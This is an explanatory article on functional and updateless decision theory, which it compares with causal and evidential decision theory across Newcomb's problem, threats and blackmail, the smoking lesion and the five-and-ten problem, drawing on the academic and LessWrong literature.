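# Functional and Updateless Decision Theory in Newcomb-like and Threat Problems

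## Decision theories, predictors and threats: the background

Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two closely related theories of rational choice. Much of their development took place on internet forums and at a private research institute from about 2009 onwards. They compete with two older theories from academic philosophy, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The four give the same advice in most ordinary choices, but differ when someone has predicted what the agent will do and already acted on that prediction. Threats are an important case, since a blackmailer who foresees a refusal has little reason to make the threat. Defenders of FDT and UDT claim that agents who follow these theories benefit from accurate predictors and leave blackmailers with nothing to gain. Critics answer that such an agent, if threatened anyway,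 will accept ruin to avoid a small payment, and that no sound theory of rationality could recommend this.

### What a decision theory is for

A decision theory specifies which option an agent ought to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats such a theory as a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside whether the beliefs are reasonable and the desires appropriate.

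Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The agent need not be selfish. Utility is not money, though writers on these puzzles usually quote it in dollars for convenience. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does the act. On the orthodox view, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, and CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all keep some version of that rule.

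The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a simple example of how the weighting can go wrong. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the effect of studying on his chance of passing. Suppose, for illustration, that passing adds 100 units of utility, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that the chance of passing is 90% with study and 50% without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, and not studying has 0.5 × 100 = 50.

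### Evidence and cause

The phrase "the chance of passing with study" has two readings, and the two older theories correspond to them. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the formulas in nearly matching form:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. The two formulas differ only in the probability they use. EDT judges an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had done it, so it uses P(s | a), the ordinary conditional probability of *s* given *a*. CDT judges an act by what it would cause, so it uses P(s | do(a)), where the "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute this probability, the agent takes its model of what causes what, sets the act to *a*, recalculates everything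 causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest as it was. Pearl's formulation of CDT is one of several, all of which make equivalent recommendations in any case that meets their background assumptions.

For the student the two formulas agree. Studying causes passing, so the 90% is right on either reading. Now change the story so that studying has no effect at all, and a conscientious temperament both sends students to the library and gets them through exams. Learning that a student had studied would still be good news about the result, so the conditional probabilities could stay at 90% and 50%, and EDT, applied naively, would still recommend the library by 80 to 50. Under CDT the chance of passing is the same whatever the student does. If it is 70%, studying scores 60 and not studying scores 70. (Defenders of EDT have replies to cases of this kind. The best known, Ellery Eells's "tickle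 defence", is that a student who can already feel his own inclination to study learns nothing further from acting on it.)

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state that CDT, EDT and FDT agree whenever an act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. In a Newcomb-like problem, the payoff of a choice depends on a prediction of that choice, or on something else correlated with the choice but not caused by it. The name comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. FDT keeps the form of the CDT formula but intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that the agent's decision process computes, so an accurate prediction of that output changes along with it.

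### Acts and policies

A second disagreement is about whether an agent should update on its observations before comparing its options. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before making those observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Standard CDT and EDT are *updateful*, meaning that the agent first updates its probabilities on what it has observed and then compares the acts still open to it. A UDT agent uses its prior to compare whole policies, and still follows the best one after making observations.

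The two standpoints can lead to opposite choices in a blackmail case. The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) imagines a highly reliable predictor who demands $100 only from people he expects to pay. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, he always exposes those who refuse, and exposure is as bad for the victim as losing $5,000. Once the demand has arrived, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $5,000, so an updateful agent pays. Judged in advance, refusing is the better policy because its expected loss is $50 (a 1% chance of losing $5,000), while the expected loss from a policy of paying is $99 (a 99% chance of losing $100).

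With these figures, however, refusing is the better policy only if exposure costs less than $9,900. If exposure cost $50,000, refusing would lose $500 on average, and paying would be the better policy as well as the better act. How well a policy of refusal performs depends on how often the blackmailer misjudges people and how much harm he can do when he does.

An agent can get the benefit of a policy by precommitting, which means binding itself in advance to an act it might later prefer not to do. If a follower of CDT hears of the blackmailer in time and can sign something that makes payment impossible, they will sign it, because signing causes the predictor to choose another target. Nobody disputes that precommitment can help, but there is disagreement about what an agent should do if it receives the demand without having precommitted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to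 precommit to an act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Precommitment takes foresight and sometimes money, and an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act needs neither. They add that, by CDT's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind, which they count against it as a theory of rationality.

Causal decision theorists answer that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even when the act that flows from it is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing Newcomb's problem, describes the theory as evaluating an act given the agent's present circumstances, regardless of how the agent came to be in them. Some defenders of CDT accept that a rational agent's preferences may shift over time in this way. Both camps can accept every figure in the blackmail example and still disagree about whether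 "rational" applies first to the act or to the policy behind it.

### Threats, offers and credibility

In ordinary usage, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. Kiener's *Coercion* describes two that Nozick distinguished: what would normally happen, and what morally ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer relative to what would normally happen, but a threat relative to what morally ought to happen. Any theory on which agents should turn down threats and accept good bargains needs some way to tell them apart.

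The economist Thomas Schelling instead defined threats by the incentives of the person making them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) defines a threat as an assertion that one will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving what Schelling calls a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. In what follows, a threat is a conditional commitment to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off.

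It is essential to the problem that carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off. A union that strikes over a few cents gives up wages, and a driver who rams a car that will not yield damages his own. A blackmailer who publishes the secret has nothing left to sell and may have exposed herself as a criminal. The purpose of the threat is to make the victim comply, so the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out after the victim has refused.

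One of Schelling's small games makes this exact. The victim moves first and either complies or refuses. If the victim refuses, the threatener can let the matter drop, which leaves the threatener with 1 and the victim with 2, or can punish, which leaves both with 0. If the victim complies, the victim gets 1 and the threatener gets more than 1. A victim who works backwards from the end sees that after a refusal the threatener will prefer 1 to 0, and so refuses. Game theorists express this point with the notion of subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if each player's strategy is a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. "Punish if refused" fails this test at the point just after a refusal, so game theorists call the threat "not credible". The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium,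 an older and weaker notion which requires only that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. If the victim complies, the threatener never has to carry out the threat and so loses nothing by making it.

To make the threat credible, the threatener has to change the game before the victim moves. In Schelling's account, a commitment works like a penalty that the threatener attaches to backing down. Here any penalty above 1 is enough, because letting a refusal pass would then be worse for the threatener than punishing it. People create such penalties by staking their reputation, by handing the decision to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat, or by giving up control, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, sorts the methods into reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs and manipulating risk. Both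 writers reject the common idea that a credible threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener, since a victim who faces a firm enough commitment compares only their own two outcomes.

The victim can use commitment too. Schelling observes that a threat cannot deter someone who has already committed to the forbidden act, and that real obstinacy or ignorance may protect someone better than a clever pretence. But the threatener must learn of the obstinacy before committing to the threat, or both sides lose. FDT and UDT in effect propose obstinacy on principle. If an agent's way of deciding leads it to refuse, and the threatener can see this beforehand, the agent needs no contract or reputation to commit itself. The outcome then depends largely on whether the threatener looks at how the agent decides, and on who commits first.

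There is also a simpler way to make an agent resist blackmail. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a follower of CDT with enough pride, who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, will refuse to pay because he prefers to. Blackmailers have as much reason to avoid him as to avoid a follower of FDT. Changing what an agent wants differs from changing its decision theory, but the example shows that resistance to blackmail is not by itself evidence for FDT.

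Schelling assumed that a threat has to reach its victim, and listed being unavailable for messages among the defences against threats. An acausal threat works only through each side's reasoning about the other, with no causal contact between them. The victim concludes that some agent, perhaps far away or not yet in existence, would punish those who fail to do what it wants, and so complies. That agent has a motive to adopt such a policy only if it expects potential victims to reason this way.

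### Where the theories came from and who holds them

The idea that a rational agent should act on the disposition it would have benefited from having predates both FDT and UDT. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of it in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and returned to the subject in 1994. In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher contributed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see what is in both boxes. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed UDT on LessWrong, a discussion site for the "rationalist" community, and in 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, set out a related theory that he named timeless decision theory. Academic philosophers were developing similar positions at about the same time. Christopher Meacham (2010) explored the proposal that agents should act as they would have committed themselves to act, and Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argued that even a causal decision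 theorist should forgo the extra thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem.

FDT came out of this work in the 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares and Levinstein describe it as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Schwarz, who works on decision theory, refereed the 2017 paper for one of the journals that considered it. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He complained, among other things, that the manuscript mentioned neither *Morals by Agreement* nor Justin Fisher's similar "disposition-based decision theory". In 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy* published a shorter defence of FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

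FDT seems to have gained no academic converts since its publication. In the 2026 essay, a critic of FDT first wrote that one academic decision theorist accepted the theory, meaning Benjamin Levinstein, then corrected the number to "literally zero" because Levinstein does not hold it. This is one opponent's impression, not a survey result, though it fits the tone of the academic responses. William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to understand why the rationality community and academic decision theorists disagree, and he rejected the theory. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy objected that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a good share of them accept some form of FDT, but did not name any.

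On LessWrong the balance is reversed, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT as the site's main theory. Supporters there do not always endorse the exact version in the 2017 paper. One commenter in *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* says that MIRI is fairly confident the right theory belongs to the same family as FDT, and regards FDT as one formalisation of it with known defects.

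Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse a blackmailer a single payment of $1 when the secret would ruin you, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares would call the payment irrational, and Schwarz concedes that neither verdict follows from premises both sides accept. He also grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT.

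## Newcomb's problem: choosing the output of a function

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already studied the agent. If she expected the agent to one-box, she put $1,000,000 in box B. Otherwise, she left it empty. She is now gone, and nobody will touch the boxes before the agent chooses. The agent knows all of this.

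Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem with three imaginary agents: Eve, who follows EDT, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT.

Eve calculates the payoff she would expect if she learned that she had taken one box, and then does the same for taking both. If she had taken one box, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she had taken both, it is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. (The paper mistakenly prints the first figure as $999,000, but gives the correct $990,000 when Fiona does the same calculation.) Eve would also take one box against a much less accurate predictor. If R is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is true for any accuracy above 50.05%.

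Carl asks what his act would cause. The contents of box B are already settled, so he assigns the same probability p to its being full whatever he does. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so he takes both. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the back of box B and who, whatever he sees there, hopes that Carl takes both. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it nearly always leaves box B empty and Carl gets only $1,000.

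### FDT's procedure

Fiona gets the same figures as Eve by a different route. Her rule, in Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

Here V is utility, E is its expected value, P is Fiona's set of probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is her graph of what depends on what. The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice with different meanings. On the left it is the act Fiona chooses, and on the right it labels the node in her graph that stands for the output of her own decision function on these inputs. This circularity is harmless because her graph can include a node for a quantity whose value she doesn't yet know.

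In Fiona's graph, arrows run from the function's node to her act, since her body will do whatever the function outputs, and to the prediction, since the predictor worked out what that output would be. A separate node represents whether the predictor got it right, which has a probability of 0.99. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and the contents of box B together determine the payoff. Carl's graph similarly has arrows from his predisposition to his act and to the prediction. But he intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, while Fiona intervenes on the function's node, which affects both her act and the prediction.

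She sets the node to "one-box" and recalculates everything downstream of it. Her act becomes one-boxing, the chance that box B is full becomes 0.99, and the expected utility is $990,000. When she sets the node to "two-box" instead, the chance that box B is full falls to 0.01 and the expected utility falls to $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected utility, so the function outputs "one-box" and she takes one box.

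By this point Fiona is almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore about 99% sure that the million is there. Why doesn't she pick up the extra thousand? Because to consider doing so she has to suppose that her function outputs "two-box", and on that supposition the predictor would have foreseen it. She doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time. She thinks it is a mistake to vary the act while holding the function's output fixed, much as it would be a mistake to imagine a working calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remained 7336. (Her supposition is mathematically false, and the five-and-ten problem shows how hard it is to reason from one of those.)

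Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer to the argument that taking two boxes is better whether box B is full or empty. That argument holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, as CDT does, so they think it restates CDT rather than giving independent support for it. If one instead holds the predictor's high accuracy fixed, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer.

The other difference between FDT and CDT is in how they handle observations. Carl updates his probabilities on what he observes, whereas Fiona's observations change which node she intervenes on. This makes no difference when box B is opaque, but it does when both boxes are transparent.

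### Why a predictor counts and a gene does not

The arrow from the function to the prediction represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Two working calculators will give the same answer to the same sum, so anyone who reads one display can infer the other, although neither machine affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case, as when a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays and would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidental similarities do not count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The predictor does not have to run the agent's function herself. She can use a mental model or notes on scratch paper that represent it accurately,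 and an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the same function runs twice. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Carl defects because he cannot influence his twin and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. His twin reasons identically, so each leaves with $1,000. Fiona's graph has a single node for the function's output, with arrows to both acts. Setting it to "cooperate" gives her $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000, so she cooperates. Eve also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma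 is Newcomb's problem with the twin in place of the predictor.

Eve and Fiona choose differently when something correlates with the choice but does not compute it. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer, which 99% of people with the lesion get, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, Eve calculates the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, so she abstains. Carl smokes because smoking doesn't cause the cancer.

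Fiona smokes too. Her decision function has an arrow to her act but none to the lesion or the cancer, because neither involves a prediction of her decision. The lesion acts through her tastes, so she cannot tell whether she is running the decision function of someone who likes smoking or of someone who doesn't. If p is the probability that she has the lesion, having the function of someone who likes smoking output "smoke" adds p × $1,000 to her expected utility and leaves her chance of cancer unchanged.

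The difference between the two problems can be seen without FDT. Before the prediction, Carl will sign a contract that binds him to take one box, because signing causes the predictor to put the million in. But he will refuse a contract that binds him not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because signing would not improve his chance of survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT followers nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion, and Eve's statistics must describe people who decide differently from her. Yudkowsky and Soares still want to keep the principle that an agent who imagines acting differently should imagine changes in everything that subjunctively depends on her function's output, and in nothing else.

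### Predictors who know very little

Some predictors resemble the twin, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that most resemble the lesion. A predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or by the agent's past behaviour. She might also have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. None of these methods involves running or representing the agent's decision function, yet any of them might do better than chance, which is roughly all that a Newcomb problem requires. Fiona would have no arrow from her function to the prediction, so she would reason as Carl does and take both boxes. MacAskill concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate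 the theory.

Suppose that equal numbers of Scots and English people take part, that 90% of the Scots one-box and 90% of the English two-box, and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. Her predictions are right 90% of the time. One-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. But within each nation, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers. Scots who two-box get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and English people who two-box get $1,000 rather than nothing.

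Defenders of FDT can accept two-boxing here. Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, separates "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones and suggests that a follower of FDT may not want to one-box in problems that are only evidential. This fits the figures, since most one-boxers are rich because they are Scottish, and leaving the $1,000 does not make anyone Scottish.

This concession weakens the case for FDT, however. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation or uses some other method. Yudkowsky and Soares also rest their main argument for FDT on how much its followers win. Against the nationality predictor, one-boxers win about nine times as much as two-boxers. If Fiona takes both boxes, she has to explain this away as Carl does, by saying that the money went to people who already differed from her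 before she chose. Demski himself grants that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like.

He also suggests that nationality might be more than just a correlation. Say 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale has something to do with why they two-box. If one of these readers supposes that her own reasoning came out differently, she might reasonably suppose the same of the others. But a change in the reasoning of 10% of Scots may well leave the prediction the same.

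MacAskill's further objection starts with a physical condition S that inclines people to one-box and also directly causes money to be in the box. S is like the lesion, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If a person instead inspects S, sees that it will make you one-box, and therefore puts the money in, FDT presumably recommends taking one box, though the only change is that S now has its effect through a person. But that person might understand the task only partly, or not at all, so the recommendation must change at some point between someone who merely passes on the influence of S and someone who truly predicts your choice. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

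Demski replies that any theory based on expected utility has sharp switches. An act worth 0.999 loses to an act worth 1, and a slight adjustment reverses the verdict. This is true, but the two acts in his example are nearly equal in value when the switch occurs, so very little is at stake. The same defence works for FDT only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let *d* be the amount by which an output of "one-box", rather than "two-box", raises the chance that box B is full. Fiona one-boxes when *d* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so she switches at *d* = 0.001. If *d* rises gradually from 0 to 0.98 as the conduit becomes a predictor, the two choices are equally good when she switches. If a process either computes her function or does not, *d* jumps from 0 to 0.98 at some arbitrary point, and the expected utility of one-boxing relative to two-boxing jumps by about $980,000. What Yudkowsky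 and Soares say about imperfect models favours the view that dependence comes in degrees, but they offer no way to measure those degrees.

The obvious candidate for a measure is correlation, meaning how likely a full box would be if you learned that your function outputs "one-box". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* explains why FDT cannot use it. Suppose the predictor tests for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. Learning that your function one-boxes would be good evidence that you lack the gene, so FDT with this measure would recommend one-boxing, and by the same reasoning it would recommend that Fiona not smoke. Counting only correlations between algorithms does not help, because the story can always include a simple algorithm that checks for the lesion and then damages the smoker's health.

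MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Its wiring is compatible with two interpretations. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator computes a different function from ours, but if it means the opposite, it computes the same function in a different notation. Demski accepts that this is a big challenge, but thinks he needs such facts anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering.

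The sharpest test of the distinction compares two predictors who always make the same predictions. In the 2026 essay, a gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, and the second box holds $1,000. One predictor tests for the gene and puts $3,000 in the opaque box if you lack it. The other bases her prediction on a simulation of you. FDT recommends taking both boxes against the gene test. Against the simulation it recommends taking only the opaque box, for an expected $2,997 rather than $1,003. The author thinks it obvious that if two methods always give the same prediction, your choice should not depend on which one the predictor used.

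He then supposes that both methods are running and that whichever signal arrives first determines the money. The order of arrival affects what Fiona should do, even though the signals always match and the box's contents are the same either way. With these payoffs, she should one-box if the simulation's signal has at least a little more than a one-in-three chance of arriving first, and otherwise she should take both boxes.

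Neither of the older theories has this trouble, since Carl takes both boxes against either predictor and Eve takes one box against either. A defender of FDT has to reject the principle, and can do so consistently. The two methods agree about what people actually do, but if Fiona's function had a different output, the simulation would change and her genes would not. This reply will convince only people who already think such suppositions should guide a choice, and the racing signals make that view look strange.

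### Newcomb problems that someone could build

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted 57 years because it is tempting to dismiss these cases as fantasy. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), he describes Newcomb problems that a rich and unscrupulous experimenter could set up today, and argues that taking both boxes is the right choice in them.

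His predictor sorts people into categories. One might consist of people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four such yes-or-no attributes give sixteen categories. To find out how often the people in each category one-box, she stages the experiment with faked evidence of her accuracy and watches what they choose, because what people say about a hypothetical choice is a poor guide to what they do. If the results don't support the accuracy she claimed, she tries again on new people with a lower claim, until she reaches an accuracy she can truthfully claim.

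She will often also need to randomise to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If she predicts the majority choice in each category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If she predicts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category, she is right about 77% of one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

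What the participants know is harder to control. If you know your category and how the predictor treats it, you know the odds before you choose, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the box and even EDT recommends taking both. This applies to the Scots and the English above if they know how the predictor works. The predictor therefore has to conceal the categories or base them on things people don't know about themselves, such as gene variants. Even then, a participant who thinks she has found a clever new argument for taking both boxes may doubt that the statistics apply to her. Neal proves that under certain symmetrical kinds of ignorance she should still trust the stated accuracy. He says that whether real people would do so is an empirical question, and that his argument only requires that we can imagine the set-up without magic.

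To argue for two-boxing, Neal first describes an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes a single prediction for everyone, and fills every opaque box if most people are one-boxers. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that the majority will choose as she does, so Eve takes one box. Yet either everyone finds a million dollars or nobody does, and in both cases two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

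Neal thinks the ordinary problem differs only in having more hidden causes. He imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian families who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else, and a predictor who might be using church rolls, library records or bowling scores. If you knew exactly how these things linked your choice to the prediction, you would take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the links are, he concludes that you should take both even without knowing them. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects this step. He argues that your choice is a symptom of what is in the box only until you learn the links, so he thinks these are two different problems and may have different answers.

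Fiona would mostly agree with Neal, since church rolls do not compute her decision function. In the impersonal version, though, she has to consider how many of the people in the statistics reason as she does. If there are enough to change the majority's choice, her function's output determines whether the boxes are full, so she takes one box.

Neal treats a predictor who is almost never wrong differently. He thinks that near-perfect accuracy requires a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, because a stray memory or a broken pencil lead can sway her deliberation. He assumes a functionalist view of the mind, on which the simulation is conscious and the participant cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the original. Suppose she gives each a probability of one half and wants the original to be rich either way. If she is the original, leaving box A costs $1,000. If she is the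 simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million. The expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so Carl should take one box. This calculation is purely causal.

If Neal is right, CDT agrees with FDT that an agent should take two boxes when the predictor relies on statistics and one when the predictor simulates the agent, and CDT reaches these answers without drawing arrows from mathematical functions. The theories still disagree about a predictor who reasons accurately about the agent's decision without creating a second mind. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such a predictor when they say that notes on scratch paper can represent a function. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes one box against this predictor, while Carl, who follows CDT, takes two. Perhaps nobody could predict people almost perfectly from notes, but with these payoffs Fiona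 will leave the $1,000 behind if, according to FDT, taking one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

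## The five-and-ten problem: what if the function had answered differently?

Fiona rejects taking both boxes by supposing that her decision function outputs "two-box". This supposition is mathematically false. A logically impossible supposition is called a counterpossible, and FDT needs a rule for working out what would follow from one. An obvious candidate is to assume the output and use ordinary proof to derive what follows about the world.

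Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT that chooses a policy by searching for proofs. The algorithm receives descriptions of the environment and the agent's own program, along with a list of possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it goes through the policies, looking for a proof that the outcome follows if the agent's program outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof, and if it finds none, it moves on to the next outcome. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do.

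In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that runs the agent's program, the best outcome is $1,001,000, but no proof shows that an action leads to it, because the predictor would have to be wrong. The next best is $1,000,000. There is a proof that if the program outputs "one-box", the predictor's copy does too and box B is full, so the algorithm one-boxes. Nobody has to specify separately that the prediction depends on the agent's function, since any proof about the whole environment has to account for every copy of the program in it.

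The difficulty is that in logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. An agent that can prove it will not do something can therefore prove anything about what happens if it does.

### How an agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly this can go. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. Let A be the agent's output and U the amount it receives. The universe is a two-line program: if A = 10 then U = 10, and if A = 5 then U = 5. The agent knows this program and its own. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

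if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, leaving the agent with $10. In fact, if the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent can reason about its own program as follows:

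1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Then the search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
2. In that case A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A = 10 is then false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well, simply because its first part is false.
4. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.

This proves only that a proof of P would make P true, or □P → P, where □P means "P is provable". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system of axioms proves □P → P, it also proves P. P is therefore provable, so the search finds the proof and the agent takes the $5. The logic contains no error, because the agent makes P true by taking the $5, and thinking for longer would not help.

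Löb's theorem says that a system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because one might expect a sound system to prove □P → P for every sentence, as a way of expressing confidence in its own proofs. The argument assumes that the system proves □P → P and uses a self-referential sentence L, built to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove both "if L is provable, then P" and that L is provable, so it can prove P. Since the system proves □P → P, P follows. So if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and P follows without any supposition.

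The argument needs very little from the notion of proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three conditions, and points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy them as well. Those logics become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences, so the trouble extends beyond agents that search for proofs. (The theorem has a more welcome use in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), where programs that prove things about each other rely on it to cooperate.)

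### Repairs that half work

The agent above takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 by default. An agent that treats the two acts alike would look for any proof about what they yield, then choose the act that yields more. If it checks short proofs first, it soon finds that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10, so it takes the $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the correct proof gets longer as the universe gets harder to predict, while the spurious proof hardly does. In a complicated enough universe, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

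Another repair is to make the agent willing to defy a proof that it will take some action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports that the agent needs this willingness, and warns that an adversary could otherwise steer it by giving it a spurious proof. If the agent would take the $10 after finding a proof that it takes the $5, then consistent axioms cannot yield that proof.

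The algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe has a similar protection when it evaluates its own options. Suppose it took the $5 because it had found a proof that taking the $5 pays $10. Taking the $5 would make that statement false, so sound axioms cannot prove it. Because the algorithm starts from the best outcome, it could be misled only by a statement that makes an act look too good, and performing the act would refute that statement. The agent in the five-and-ten problem relies on a statement that makes an act look too bad, and it never performs the act that would refute it.

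The algorithm that provides this protection needs a proof of one definite outcome, so it cannot handle chance. It also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a search will ever end. And it fails when it evaluates the options of a simpler program. Suppose a program always outputs "Low" in an environment that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". One can prove that this program does not output "Medium", and therefore also that if it did, it would get 3. The algorithm may then select "Medium" as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program chose "High", and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

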